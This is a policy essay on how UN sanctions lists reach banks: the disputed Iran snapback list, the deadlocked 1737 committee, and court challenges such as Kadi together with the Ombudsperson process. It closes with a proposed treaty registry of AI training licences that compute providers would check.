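The list's status can be unclear even in a state that applies it. In its August 2026 guidance, the Bank of Mauritius includes resolution 1737 among those whose lists banks must follow within 24 hours. But an annex to the guidance lists 15 UN sanctions regimes as active and omits Iran, so a compliance officer who read only the annex could conclude that the bank need not apply the Iran list. The omission is probably an oversight, because the annex still includes Mali, whose UN sanctions have ended. A Mauritian bank should follow the main text,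 especially as Mauritian law covers anyone the Security Council lists.

There seems to be no public record of which states have told their banks to apply the names. Requests to the 1737 committee to release frozen money are one clue, since a state has no reason to ask for an exemption from a freeze it does not apply. The committee had received nine such requests by March 2026 and 13 by June, and France said they came from states in several regions.

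In June, France, the UK, the US, Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates called on all UN members to implement the sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). Bahrain and the UAE matter here because they are financial centres across the Gulf from Iran, though a joint statement in New York does not prove that a regulator has inspected any banks. China and Russia have told the committee in writing that the sanctions do not bind them. Many other governments have probably said nothing in public.

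### Three banks and one payment

Suppose that in December 2025 a customer asks each of three banks to pay $20,000 to Behineh Trading Co. The UN lists the company as IRe.009, and Guernsey's regulator included that number when it passed on the FCDO notice.

| | London | Shanghai | A state that has said nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's position | The sanctions bind every state | The sanctions do not exist | Unknown |
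| Alert from the UN's file | Yes | Yes, unless the bank filters out Iranian entries | Yes |
| Legal duty to refuse | Yes | Apparently none | Depends on how its law adopts UN lists |
| Main risk in paying | A penalty from OFSI | Trouble with American banks if OFAC also lists the company | A later finding that the bank broke the law |
| Main risk in refusing | Almost none | A complaint or claim from the customer | A complaint or claim from the customer |

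The bank in London has the easy case. British law decides the matter, so the bank need not form a view on snapback.

The bank in Shanghai can't stop using the UN's file, because China still recognises the UN's other lists. China's foreign ministry posted a copy of the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends Two Entries* (2025), a press release dated nine days after the Iranian names returned. The bank could separate the Iran entries from the ISIL and Al-Qaida entries by their reference numbers, which begin with "IR" and "QD" respectively. If it needs dollars, it would also have to check OFAC's list.

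In the third state, the answer depends on its legislation. If the law refers to the UN's lists as they stand from day to day, the duty may already exist even though no official has mentioned Iran. If the law requires an order for each change, as in Pakistan, there is no duty until a minister signs one. A bank in the third state cannot tell whether the government rejects the list, has not yet dealt with it or hopes to avoid offending anybody. The sensible course is to hold the payment briefly and ask the regulator for a written answer. However, refusing the payment costs less, and a correspondent bank in London or New York might block it anyway.

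The same uncertainty could affect countries' FATF grades on Recommendation 7, which covers freezes of this kind. Assessors visiting a country that has ignored the Iranian names will have to decide whether it has been late in applying them since September 2025 or had nothing to apply.

### A committee without a chair

Under snapback, China and Russia could not veto the return of the names to the list, but they can block almost anything the 1737 committee tries to do to maintain it, because the committee decides by consensus. In a joint statement of March 2026, quoted in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, they said that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the committee or its panel of experts.

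Council members could not agree on a chair for the 1737 committee. Since they choose the chairs of all their committees as a package, the dispute also held up the other appointments, including the chair of the 1267 committee. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026). In the meantime, the state holding the Council's monthly presidency could chair the 1737 committee, as the United States did in March. China's turn would have come in May, but China denies that the committee exists.

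The committee held no meetings between September 2025 and June 2026, but it still received business in writing. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), all 13 exemption requests went through, but an American proposal to update the sanctions list and a UN proposal to appoint eight experts did not. China and Russia also blocked two committee reports to the Council, one drafted by the United States in March and the other by Colombia in June.

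The exemptions succeeded because China and Russia did not object to the requests, although they answered each one with a letter stating that they did not recognise the committee. An objection would have kept the money frozen, which neither country wants. They did object when silence would have allowed work on the sanctions to continue. The United States argued that their formal objection to a report showed that the committee "exists and is functional", but a state can object to a document without accepting that the body behind it is lawful.

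The more practical problem for banks is that updates are blocked. The restored entries date from before July 2015, and since then companies may have changed their names, addresses or owners, and people may have new passports. The 1737 committee can't correct even a spelling, as the 1267 committee could with Nabagala's surname, unless China and Russia agree to recognise it. Britain can add details to its own copy, but a bank that relies on the UN's file will keep screening against the old details.

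The Council has still discussed the subject, because votes on its agenda are procedural and no member can veto them. Such votes passed by 11 to 2 in March and in June, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. At the June meeting, Liberia proposed that the Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could function, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. That might fill part of the gap, but Russia already considers the Secretariat's conduct unlawful and is unlikely to welcome a larger role for it.

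Another attempt to get the sanctions committee working again came on 10 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council. Russia and China opposed the attempt (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

### The veto of the expert panel

The committee has no fixed term, but snapback revived the mandate of the panel of experts that assists it for one year, until 26 September 2026. The panel was supposed to monitor the sanctions, report breaches to the Council and recommend responses. No expert ever started work, because the committee never approved the UN Secretary-General's candidates.

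On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Because the vote was substantive, the two vetoes defeated the proposal. The asset freezes and the list did not depend on the mandate, and they remain as they were.

Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) gives both sides' explanations for the vetoes. Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, said they were no surprise because the experts would have exposed forbidden co-operation between Iran and its partners. The United States accuses Russia of buying Iranian drones and ballistic missiles, which gives Russia an obvious reason to avoid an inquiry. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft had no legal basis because snapback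 had never happened. His position is at least consistent, because Russia had said the same in the Council before the sanctions returned.

Russia had already used its veto in March 2024 to end a similar panel on North Korea. That was a greater loss, because the North Korean panel had spent years investigating breaches and publishing its findings. A panel's reports can give banks information that a list of names cannot, such as descriptions of front companies or payment routes. The sanctions on North Korea continued, and a group of states that includes France, Germany, the UK and the US set up a monitoring team outside the UN to replace the panel.

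Such a team needs no approval from Russia or China, and its members can share intelligence and publish reports whenever they like. But they all support the sanctions, so a neutral government has more reason to doubt their findings than those of a panel serving the whole Council. The team also cannot cite a Council mandate when it asks an unwilling state for bank or shipping records. It is still better than no monitoring, especially if it publishes enough evidence for others to check.

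After the veto, France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions on Iran, and the Associated Press mentioned the North Korean arrangement as one possible model. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*). If the plan needs a Council resolution, it will face the same two vetoes, so a team outside the UN seems more likely. Such a team could tell banks which front companies to look for, but it could not change the UN's list.

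## The Kadi case and the people who contest their listing

On 17 October 2001, five weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington, the 1267 committee added the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi to its list. The European Commission copied his name into the EU's list two days later without seeing any evidence against him, and every bank in the EU then had to freeze his money. Nobody told Kadi what he was supposed to have done, and he had no way to put his side to the UN himself. He sued in the EU's courts instead, and the dispute lasted until July 2013.

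The Council had begun naming individuals only the year before. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) quotes a senior UN official who recalls that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had expected to list political figures, to whom they applied a different standard of protection, rather than businessmen and charity workers.

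### What the EU's courts decided

Kadi lost at first. In 2005 the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court, reasoned that the EU had merely carried out a binding UN decision, so reviewing the EU's regulation would amount to reviewing the Security Council's decision. The court would step in only if the Council had broken one of the few rules that no state may set aside, such as the ban on torture, and it found no such breach.

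The Court of Justice, the higher court, reversed that ruling on 3 September 2008. It agreed that it had no power over the UN's decision. But the freeze on Kadi's money in Europe rested on Regulation 881/2002, an EU act, and every EU act must respect fundamental rights. The court held that the UN Charter's priority over other treaties does not extend to the EU's own constitutional principles.

The court accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's assets without warning, since a warning would have let him move the money. But the EU should have given him its reasons at the time or soon afterwards, and it never did. He therefore could not answer the case against him, and the court could not review it. For the same reason, the court found that the freeze unjustifiably restricted his right to property. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi and a foundation in Sweden, but left the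 freeze on both in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its mistake.

The Commission got a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi and read his reply. It relisted him on 28 November 2008, just before the three months ran out. Kadi sued again. The lower court ruled for him in 2010, but the Commission, the Council of the EU and the UK appealed, and the freeze continued during the appeal under the EU courts' rules. The UN committee removed him from its list on 5 October 2012, after a review by its Ombudsperson, and the EU followed within days.

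In its final judgment, on 18 July 2013, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals and set a stricter test than in 2008. If a listed person disputes the reasons, the EU must be able to support at least one of them with information or evidence. Judges may look at secret evidence and decide how much of it the person needs to know. The court considered most of the allegations against Kadi specific enough for him to answer, but one, that firms in Albania had passed money to extremists, did not identify the firms or give any dates. None of the allegations met the test, because the Commission had only the UN's summary and no evidence to support it.

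The EU's courts ruled for Kadi three times, but only the UN's decision to remove him from its list released his money. In March 2012, a federal court in Washington upheld OFAC's separate designation of him. OFAC removed him in November 2014, two years after the UN did.

Critics of the 2008 judgment say that the distinction between the UN's decision and the EU's act is artificial, since the EU had copied the name and had no grounds of its own. They are right that if a court annuls the EU act and banks release the money, the member states break their duty under the Charter, whichever text the court says it reviewed. But under the 2005 ruling, no EU court could have asked whether there was any evidence against Kadi, and a mistake could have kept him on the list for life.

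### Nada and Ahmed: what a state may do

Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-born businessman with Italian citizenship, lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian town of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. The UN listed him in November 2001. Switzerland applied the UN travel ban and barred him from crossing its territory, so for about six years he could hardly leave the town, even to see a doctor. Swiss prosecutors dropped their investigation of him in 2005, but Switzerland did not tell the UN committee until 2009, the year the committee removed him from the list. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and had given him no effective remedy. The court held that Switzerland had some freedom in how it applied the ban, and should have used it to adapt the ban to an elderly man living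 in an enclave. A state with any such freedom must therefore use it before it can argue that the UN left it no choice. The court did not decide whether the UN Charter overrides human-rights treaties.

The UK Supreme Court's *Ahmed* judgment of January 2010 concerned who within a state may restrict rights. British ministers had frozen assets by orders under the United Nations Act 1946, which allows them to do what is "necessary or expedient" to carry out Security Council decisions. The court held that such general words did not allow ministers to take away a person's access to a court, and that only Parliament could authorise this, in clear terms. It therefore struck down the part of an order that froze the funds of people on the UN's list. It also struck down a second order, which covered people Britain itself had named under resolution 1373, because it allowed freezes on reasonable suspicion,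 which the resolution did not require. Two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed an emergency law to restore the freezes under the second order. The claimants on the UN's list gained little in practice, because Regulation 881/2002 still kept their money frozen in Britain.

One of those claimants was Hani al-Sayyid al-Sebai Yusif, the Egyptian with a London address whose entry the committee amended in November 2026. He won in the UK Supreme Court in 2010 and in the EU's lower court in 2014. In 2016 he lost another British case, over the Foreign Secretary's decision in 2005 to lift a hold on his listing. He is still on the list because no court can make the committee remove a name.

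In Britain, the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 now provides the clear authority that was missing in 2010, and lets ministers give the UN's list automatic effect. A listed person can ask the Foreign Secretary to use best endeavours to get their name removed from the UN's list, and can go to court if the Foreign Secretary refuses. The court can make the Foreign Secretary reconsider, but it cannot remove the name itself.

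### How the Ombudsperson works

The UN improved its procedure in stages. From 2002 a listed person could ask their home state to raise the case with the state that had proposed the listing. If the two states agreed, they could ask the committee to review it. The case of the Belgian couple Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck showed how little this could achieve. Belgium had proposed listing them, and in 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to request their removal. It did so, but other committee members objected, and the couple stayed on the list until 2009.

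According to Biersteker and van den Herik, the Kadi litigation raised fears that the EU's highest court would order member states to stop applying binding UN sanctions, and that other countries would then take their duty to apply them less seriously. In December 2009 the Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson for the 1267 list.

Any person, group or company on the list can petition the Ombudsperson, as can a lawyer or the estate of someone who has died. States cannot, since they can go to the committee directly. The stages are set out in an annex to resolution 2734, published in draft as the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024). The table compares them with the case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman whom the committee removed in 2025:

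| Stage | Time allowed | Dumont's case |
|---|---|---|
| The Ombudsperson asks states and the Monitoring Team for information | Four months, plus up to two | 28 December 2023 to 28 June 2024 |
| The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner and writes a report | Two months, plus up to two | To 28 October 2024 |
| The committee reads and discusses the report | 30 days | To 23 December 2024 |
| Waiting period before removal | 60 days | To 21 February 2025 |

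Without extensions the process takes about nine months, but Dumont's took almost fourteen. Translation probably accounted for part of the extra time, because the committee's 30 days to review the report start when it receives the report in all six official UN languages.

The Ombudsperson's report ends with a recommendation to keep or remove the name. If the recommendation is to keep it, the name stays unless a committee member asks for its removal and all the others agree. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member that cannot persuade the other fourteen to keep the sanctions may have the case sent to the Security Council, which then has 60 days to decide, and the freeze continues in the meantime. In theory, a permanent member could use its veto there to get around the rule. Biersteker and van den Herik report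 that, as of January 2025, the UN had never overturned a recommendation to remove a name.

The Ombudsperson considers whether a person should be on the list now, and the committee need not admit that the original listing was a mistake. The Ombudsperson should also ask the petitioner to sign a statement that they have no ties to ISIL or Al-Qaida and will not form any. This approach makes it easier for governments to agree to a removal, but someone whom the UN wrongly listed in 2001 gets no finding that the listing was wrong. In Kadi's final judgment, by contrast, the court stated publicly that nobody had substantiated the case against him.

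### How petitioners fare

By 28 March 2025 the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 112 petitions and the committee had decided 105 of them, according to *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025* by Richard Malanjum (2025), a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then the Ombudsperson. The committee had granted 72 petitions (69%), which removed 67 individuals and 28 entities from the list, and had refused 33.

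The rate has fallen sharply, however. By August 2018 the committee had granted 57 of 74 petitions, or 77%, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2018). Subtracting those figures from the later ones leaves 31 decisions between 2018 and 2025, of which 15 (48%) favoured the petitioner. The most likely explanation is that people with weak cases against them, many listed in the rush after September 2001, petitioned early. The later Ombudspersons may also have been stricter.

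Few people now apply. The office accepted one new petition in the six months to March 2025, although the list had more than 300 names. Malanjum thought many listed people and some of their governments did not know the office existed, and he raised this with several states in South-East Asia. Some listed people are also in hiding, and others may have no grounds for removal.

The petitioner still does not see all the evidence. The Ombudsperson may not disclose what a state has supplied in confidence without that state's written consent, and can give the petitioner only a redacted report after the decision. But the Ombudsperson can read some of the classified material, and by March 2025 the office had 22 standing arrangements with states for access to it. States are free to withhold it, and in the three cases that closed in the previous six months, one government did not answer.

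The office is also short of money. In one case the UN could not pay for Malanjum to travel to interview the petitioner and a character witness, so the committee allowed two extra months. Malanjum worked as a consultant whose contract depended on each budget, even though he had to tell powerful governments when they were wrong. The UN Secretary-General's *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024) had reappointed him until February 2027, but in March 2025 he announced that he would leave that October. He gave notice early so that the UN could find a successor in time. After an earlier Ombudsperson left in August 2017, the UN took more than nine months to appoint the next one.

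Disputes in the Council can slow petitions too. The committee's chair has to put the report on the agenda, and the 60 days before a removal begin only when the committee has finished discussing it. When Malanjum wrote in March 2025, the committee still had no chair for that year. The 2026 appointments were running late even before the dispute over the Iran committee held them up. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the delay to the five permanent members, who received a proposed allocation by October 2025 and did not respond until late December. The United States apparently objected to Colombia chairing the Haiti committee, and Colombia gave way that month. A caretaker chair can put a petition on the agenda, but has less time to follow a case because the role changes hands every month.

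### The UN lists without an Ombudsperson

The Ombudsperson covers only the 1267 list. People on the UN's other lists, including those for the Taliban, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Haiti, have to use the focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that the Council set up in 2006. In 2024 those lists accounted for 520 of the UN's 864 listings, or 60%. The share has since risen to about two-thirds because the 121 Iranian names were restored.

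Until recently the focal point did little more than forward requests to the committee concerned. Some Council members wanted to extend the Ombudsperson's mandate to all the lists. In October 2022 the Council declared its intention to consider this for Haiti, but a year later it promised only to develop fair procedures there, including through the focal point. Resolution 2744 of July 2024 then reformed the focal point itself:

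| | Focal point before the reform | Focal point after the reform | Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers information from states | No | Up to four months | Four to six months |
| Holds a dialogue with the petitioner | No | Two months | Two to four months |
| Writes a report for the committee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends an outcome | No | No | Yes |
| If committee members disagree | The name stays | The name stays | After a recommendation to remove it, the name comes off unless the case goes to the Council |

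The reform gives petitioners a hearing, but a single committee member can still keep them on the list without having to answer an independent recommendation. As of January 2025 the UN had not yet put the new procedure into practice.

Lawsuits have shifted to these other lists. Biersteker and van den Herik count 51 legal challenges to UN listings between 2000 and 2023. Before the Ombudsperson started work in 2010, 17 of the 18 challenges concerned the 1267 list. They write that all 17 challenges since 2017 concerned other lists, although their annex includes an appeal by people on the 1267 list that ended in June 2017. Several Iranian banks and shipping firms in the count were also contesting the EU's own listings. The shift is still large, and it suggests that both the courts and people on the 1267 list came to see the Ombudsperson as a workable alternative to litigation.

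Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, used both routes. An EU court annulled the EU's travel restrictions on her in 2021, and the EU lost its appeal in 2023. She also petitioned through the old focal point with the support of Libya's government, and the UN committee lifted her travel ban in October 2023 but has kept the freeze on her assets.

The like-minded states, a group of thirteen mostly European countries, have campaigned for fairer procedures since 2005. In a letter to the Council in May 2024, they proposed ways to strengthen the Ombudsperson. Biersteker and van den Herik, whose paper draws on ideas from the Swiss foreign ministry, also want the focal point to have guaranteed independence and enough staff and money, and they want the committee to decide every petition. Because the focal point may not make a recommendation, they suggest that it arrange its report so that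 an impartial reader can see which outcome the evidence supports. A government that opposed recommendations in 2024 would probably recognise this as a way around the rule.

### Speed and review

Freezing money quickly only partly conflicts with reviewing the listing fairly. Even in 2008, the Court of Justice accepted that the EU could freeze Kadi's money first and give its reasons afterwards. A state can therefore give UN listings automatic effect and still allow a thorough review later.

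A conflict arises if a national court finds no evidence for a listing but the UN keeps the name on its list. If the court can end the freeze, the list no longer has the same effect everywhere. The person can use a bank in that country but not in its neighbours, and can move any unfrozen money there. The state also breaks its duty under the UN Charter, and other governments may start to treat the list as optional. If the court cannot end the freeze, an innocent person may go without access to their money for years, and the government that could correct the mistake may be one they have no connection to.

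Governments that propose names also object that court review could expose their sources. If they expect a judge in Luxembourg to ask for an intercepted phone call, they may withhold the intelligence and leave a dangerous person off the list. The 2013 judgment allows for closed evidence, and many states already have arrangements for showing confidential material to the Ombudsperson. A state may still refuse to share its evidence because it can't control what a foreign court does, but it is then asking every other state to keep someone's money frozen on its word alone.

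The longer a freeze lasts, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Pavlidis describes targeted sanctions as a hybrid of administrative and criminal law, preventive in purpose but often punitive in effect, and argues that they need time limits. A suspicion may justify a freeze of a few weeks, but Kadi's lasted eleven years, longer than many prison sentences, and the EU never had more than a summary to justify it.

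Mistaken listings are best corrected at the UN, because removal there ends the duty to freeze in every country. The Council already urges listed people to petition the Ombudsperson before they sue, but courts still need the power to act if that fails. The Council created the Ombudsperson under pressure from the courts, and has been slower to offer the same protection on lists that attracted fewer lawsuits. A reasonable rule would be to freeze at once, give the UN a year or so to review the case, and then let a national court end the freeze if nobody will show the court any evidence. Such rulings would be rare, since there have been only 51 challenges in over twenty years, some of them not really about UN listings. Delays in putting UN listings into national law and the dispute over Iran have already made the lists far less uniform than a few court rulings would.

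Someone who successfully petitions to be removed from the list may still be unable to get a bank account. Biersteker and van den Herik warn that private firms may still count a former listing against a person, and propose legal assistance for people in this position. The focal point can forward letters to the 1267 committee from people who have been removed from the list and from customers whom banks have mistaken for someone on it. The committee can confirm that a person is not listed, but it cannot require a bank to accept them as a customer.

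## A proposed treaty registry of AI licences checked by compute providers

A chain like the one from the Security Council to banks could in principle control access to AI chips. A treaty could require every company that wants to train a very large AI model to hold a licence, and an international body could keep a registry of the licences. A company that wanted to rent the necessary chips would give its licence number to the compute provider, the cloud company or data-centre operator that owns them. The provider would look up the number in the registry and refuse the customer if the licence was missing or withdrawn.

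No such treaty or registry exists as of December 2026. Several published proposals contain parts of the design, but none seems to contain all of it.

The proposal relies on the large amount of computing power needed to train the biggest AI models. In training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of operations it takes, mostly additions and multiplications. Because the chips are expensive, many AI companies rent them from firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These firms can cut off a customer's computing power much as a bank can block an account.

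### What exists at the end of 2026

The last step, checks by compute providers, partly exists. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI models in use, rates licensing and access control on cloud platforms as "currently deployable". The platforms already give access only to identified customers under written terms, and they can withdraw it from a whole organisation, one project or a single access key. But these controls rest on private contracts with no treaty behind them, and they cover the use of existing models, not who may train a new one.

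Governments have so far produced appeals and voluntary promises. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier AI, and for a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October the White House and some leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation.

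Lawyers have begun to work on firmer measures. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and release frontier models.

Rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). If so, governments might write the treaty as hurriedly as the Council expanded its terrorist list in the months after September 2001, and leave out safeguards such as a right of appeal. That is a reason to work out the details before a crisis.

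### The closest proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows partly from the FATF and proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, not companies or individual projects. A state would not get a certificate if its rules were lax or it did not enforce them. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states specialised chips. Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the report, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. No state has yet founded the organisation. The oversight body that the 21 leaders mentioned might become something similar.

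Under "know your customer" rules, a bank must establish who a customer is and who ultimately owns it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government apply such rules to anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. Providers would also report customers that match a government profile of high risk. The suggested warning signs include being on OFAC's SDN List or based in a country on the FATF's list of high-risk jurisdictions, so compute providers would check lists that banks also use.

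Part of this briefly became American policy. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for US providers to report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rules.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the compute provider a larger role, in which it would protect its customers' models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. One example of enforcement is refusing a customer that lacks a developer's licence, which is the check a registry would need. Heim and colleagues used the Biden order as their case study, so its revocation removed the legal basis they had hoped to build on.

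The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, has published a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with some exceptions. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need individual approval, and smaller runs would need none. The parties would also give a technical body a register of all large clusters of AI chips and update it at least every 90 days. The draft does not include a list of licensed companies.

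*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, including this one. Two require compute providers to check their customers' identities, and two require licences for developers or users. Only Miotti and colleagues' proposal requires both. Seven include a register of chip locations, but the comparison has no category for a register of licence holders. A licence registry would thus combine measures that researchers have mostly proposed separately.

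### A list of permissions instead of prohibitions

A sanctions list names people whom banks must refuse, and everyone else is free to open an account. A licence registry names companies that providers may serve, and every other company is barred from large training runs. The same delay therefore has opposite effects:

| | Sanctions list | Licence registry |
|---|---|---|
| A new entry arrives late | A listed person can still move money | A licensed company has to wait |
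| A removal arrives late | A cleared person cannot use their money | A company that has lost its licence keeps training |
| The file is missing or unreadable | The bank serves everyone, including listed people | The provider refuses everyone, including licensed companies |

The bottom row shows one advantage of the registry, which is that companies would complain about some of its faults. Starling took more than five years to notice that it was screening against only a fraction of the sanctions list, because nobody complains about a missing alert. If a compute provider loaded only a fraction of the licences, the licensed companies it turned away would complain on the first day. Nobody would complain about a fault that let unlicensed customers through, such as software that accepted any number with the right count of digits.

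### The treaty body

The UN's method of publication would also work well for the registry, which could be a single file that software can read, with a permanent number for each entry.

The registry would have weaker authority than the Security Council's sanctions lists, because a new treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The Council could in theory order every state to respect the registry, but the United States and China, the two main centres of frontier AI, could each veto that.

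Requiring consensus in a registry would also let a government hold back a foreign competitor, because one objection to a licence would leave the company barred. In the 1267 committee, by contrast, one objection prevents a listing and leaves the person free. The draft by Scher and colleagues carries this risk because inspectors from both the United States and China must approve each medium-sized training run in writing at the site, and either side may refuse.

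Withdrawals have the reverse problem, because if they needed consensus, a government could protect its own company by objecting. Under the draft, the technical body can order a pause when monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour in a model. But the United States and China, initially the only members of the treaty's executive council, can each veto the body's decisions.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the technical body suspend a licence on its own authority for 30 days. The suspension would then lapse unless the member states confirmed it. The draft already has a rule like this for urgent changes to its thresholds.

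The treaty would also have to specify who decides whether a licence is valid. Otherwise, two governments could interpret the same record differently, as governments now do with the Iranian names on the UN sanctions list.

### National law

A compute provider, like a bank, would not be a party to the treaty, so national law would have to oblige it to refuse unlicensed customers and protect it from their claims for breach of contract. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would require each state to prevent prohibited training within its jurisdiction but let the state choose the legal method.

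States could apply the registry through any of the methods they use for UN listings. A country could pass one law that always refers to the registry's current version, as Britain does with the 1267 list. It could set a 24-hour limit, as Mauritius does, or require a new legal act for each change, as the EU does.

Automatic effect is easy to defend when the registry grants a licence, because nobody loses anything. Withdrawing a licence could seriously harm a company, and a court might object if ministers had relied on vague general powers to give withdrawals automatic effect. The UK Supreme Court objected to asset freezes made under such powers in *Ahmed*, so parliaments should clearly authorise the automatic effect of withdrawals from the start.

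### What a delay of 20 days would allow

Suppose the treaty body withdraws a company's licence while the company is training a model on 100,000 rented chips. The ministerial order required by national law takes 20 days, and the provider lets the run continue until then. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft treaty uses as its standard.

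The calculation has three steps:

- 100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 4 × 10¹⁹ × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day
- 3.5 × 10²⁴ × 20 days = about 7 × 10²⁵ operations

The table repeats this for faster procedures. Its benchmark is 10²⁴ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Their treaty would not normally license a run of this size, so the example assumes a more permissive treaty.

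| How the withdrawal takes effect | Longest delay | Operations added | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial order | 20 days | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 69 |
| National law with a 24-hour limit | 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 |
| Automatic, and the provider checks every four hours | 4 hours | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Automatic, and the provider checks every minute | 1 minute | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 0.002 |

Even the 24-hour limit, which is strict by the standards of sanctions law, allows a lot of training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The company in the example would exceed that in 21 hours. The nine days the EU took to add Hamidah Nabagala to its list would allow about ten times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 took.

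If registry changes take effect automatically, there is no legal delay, but the provider still has to check the registry. One data company has fetched the UN's file every four hours, which would be rather slow here. Checking every minute would take little computing, since the software only has to look up one number.

The damage also depends on how far the run has got. If it had 18 days left, the company would finish its model before the ministerial order arrived, despite the withdrawal. A bank that acts late can still freeze the money left in the account, but a provider cannot undo the training, and the company may already have copied the model elsewhere. The treaty could require companies to delete any version they saved after the withdrawal, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy remained.

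Delays in granting licences also cost money. If the same company had to wait 20 days for a licence while its chips stood idle, it would lose 48 million chip-hours, worth $96 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company would complain, but a company that had lost its licence would have good reason to keep quiet about a delay. Officials would therefore hear much more about slow grants than about slow withdrawals, and might assign too few staff to withdrawals.

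Licences that expired every day unless the registry renewed them would solve part of this problem. The treaty body could withdraw a licence by not renewing it, and no ministry would have to forward a notice. The training run could then continue for a day at most. However, a failure of the registry's computers could stop every licensed run in the world. A grace period of a few hours would reduce that risk, but would also allow a few more hours of training after each withdrawal.

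### The regulator

A handful of large providers could read the registry directly, so a national regulator would have little reason to forward notices. The regulator's main job would be to check that the providers complied with the registry.

US banking history suggests that such rules need enforcement from the start. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

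A regulator could test a compute provider more easily than a bank. An official could pose as a customer, ask for 50,000 chips under a withdrawn licence and see whether the provider refused. There are so few providers that the regulator could test each one every month. It would also need engineers who understood data centres, who might be hard to hire on government salaries.

Someone would then have to check the regulators. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body similar to the FATF, which would share information and help align national rules and enforcement. Countries could take its grades seriously to protect their access to advanced chips, as they take the FATF's seriously to protect their access to foreign banks. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" whose members would sell such chips only to countries that properly supervised their compute providers.

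This pressure would work less well than grey-listing on the countries that matter most. In 2024 the United States and its allies controlled production of the most advanced chips, but China is building its own supply chain. A country that can make good chips could ignore a poor grade far more easily than Pakistan could ignore the grey list.

### The compute provider

A provider would only have to look for an exact match to a licence number in the registry, so it would avoid the name matching that takes up so much of a bank's time.

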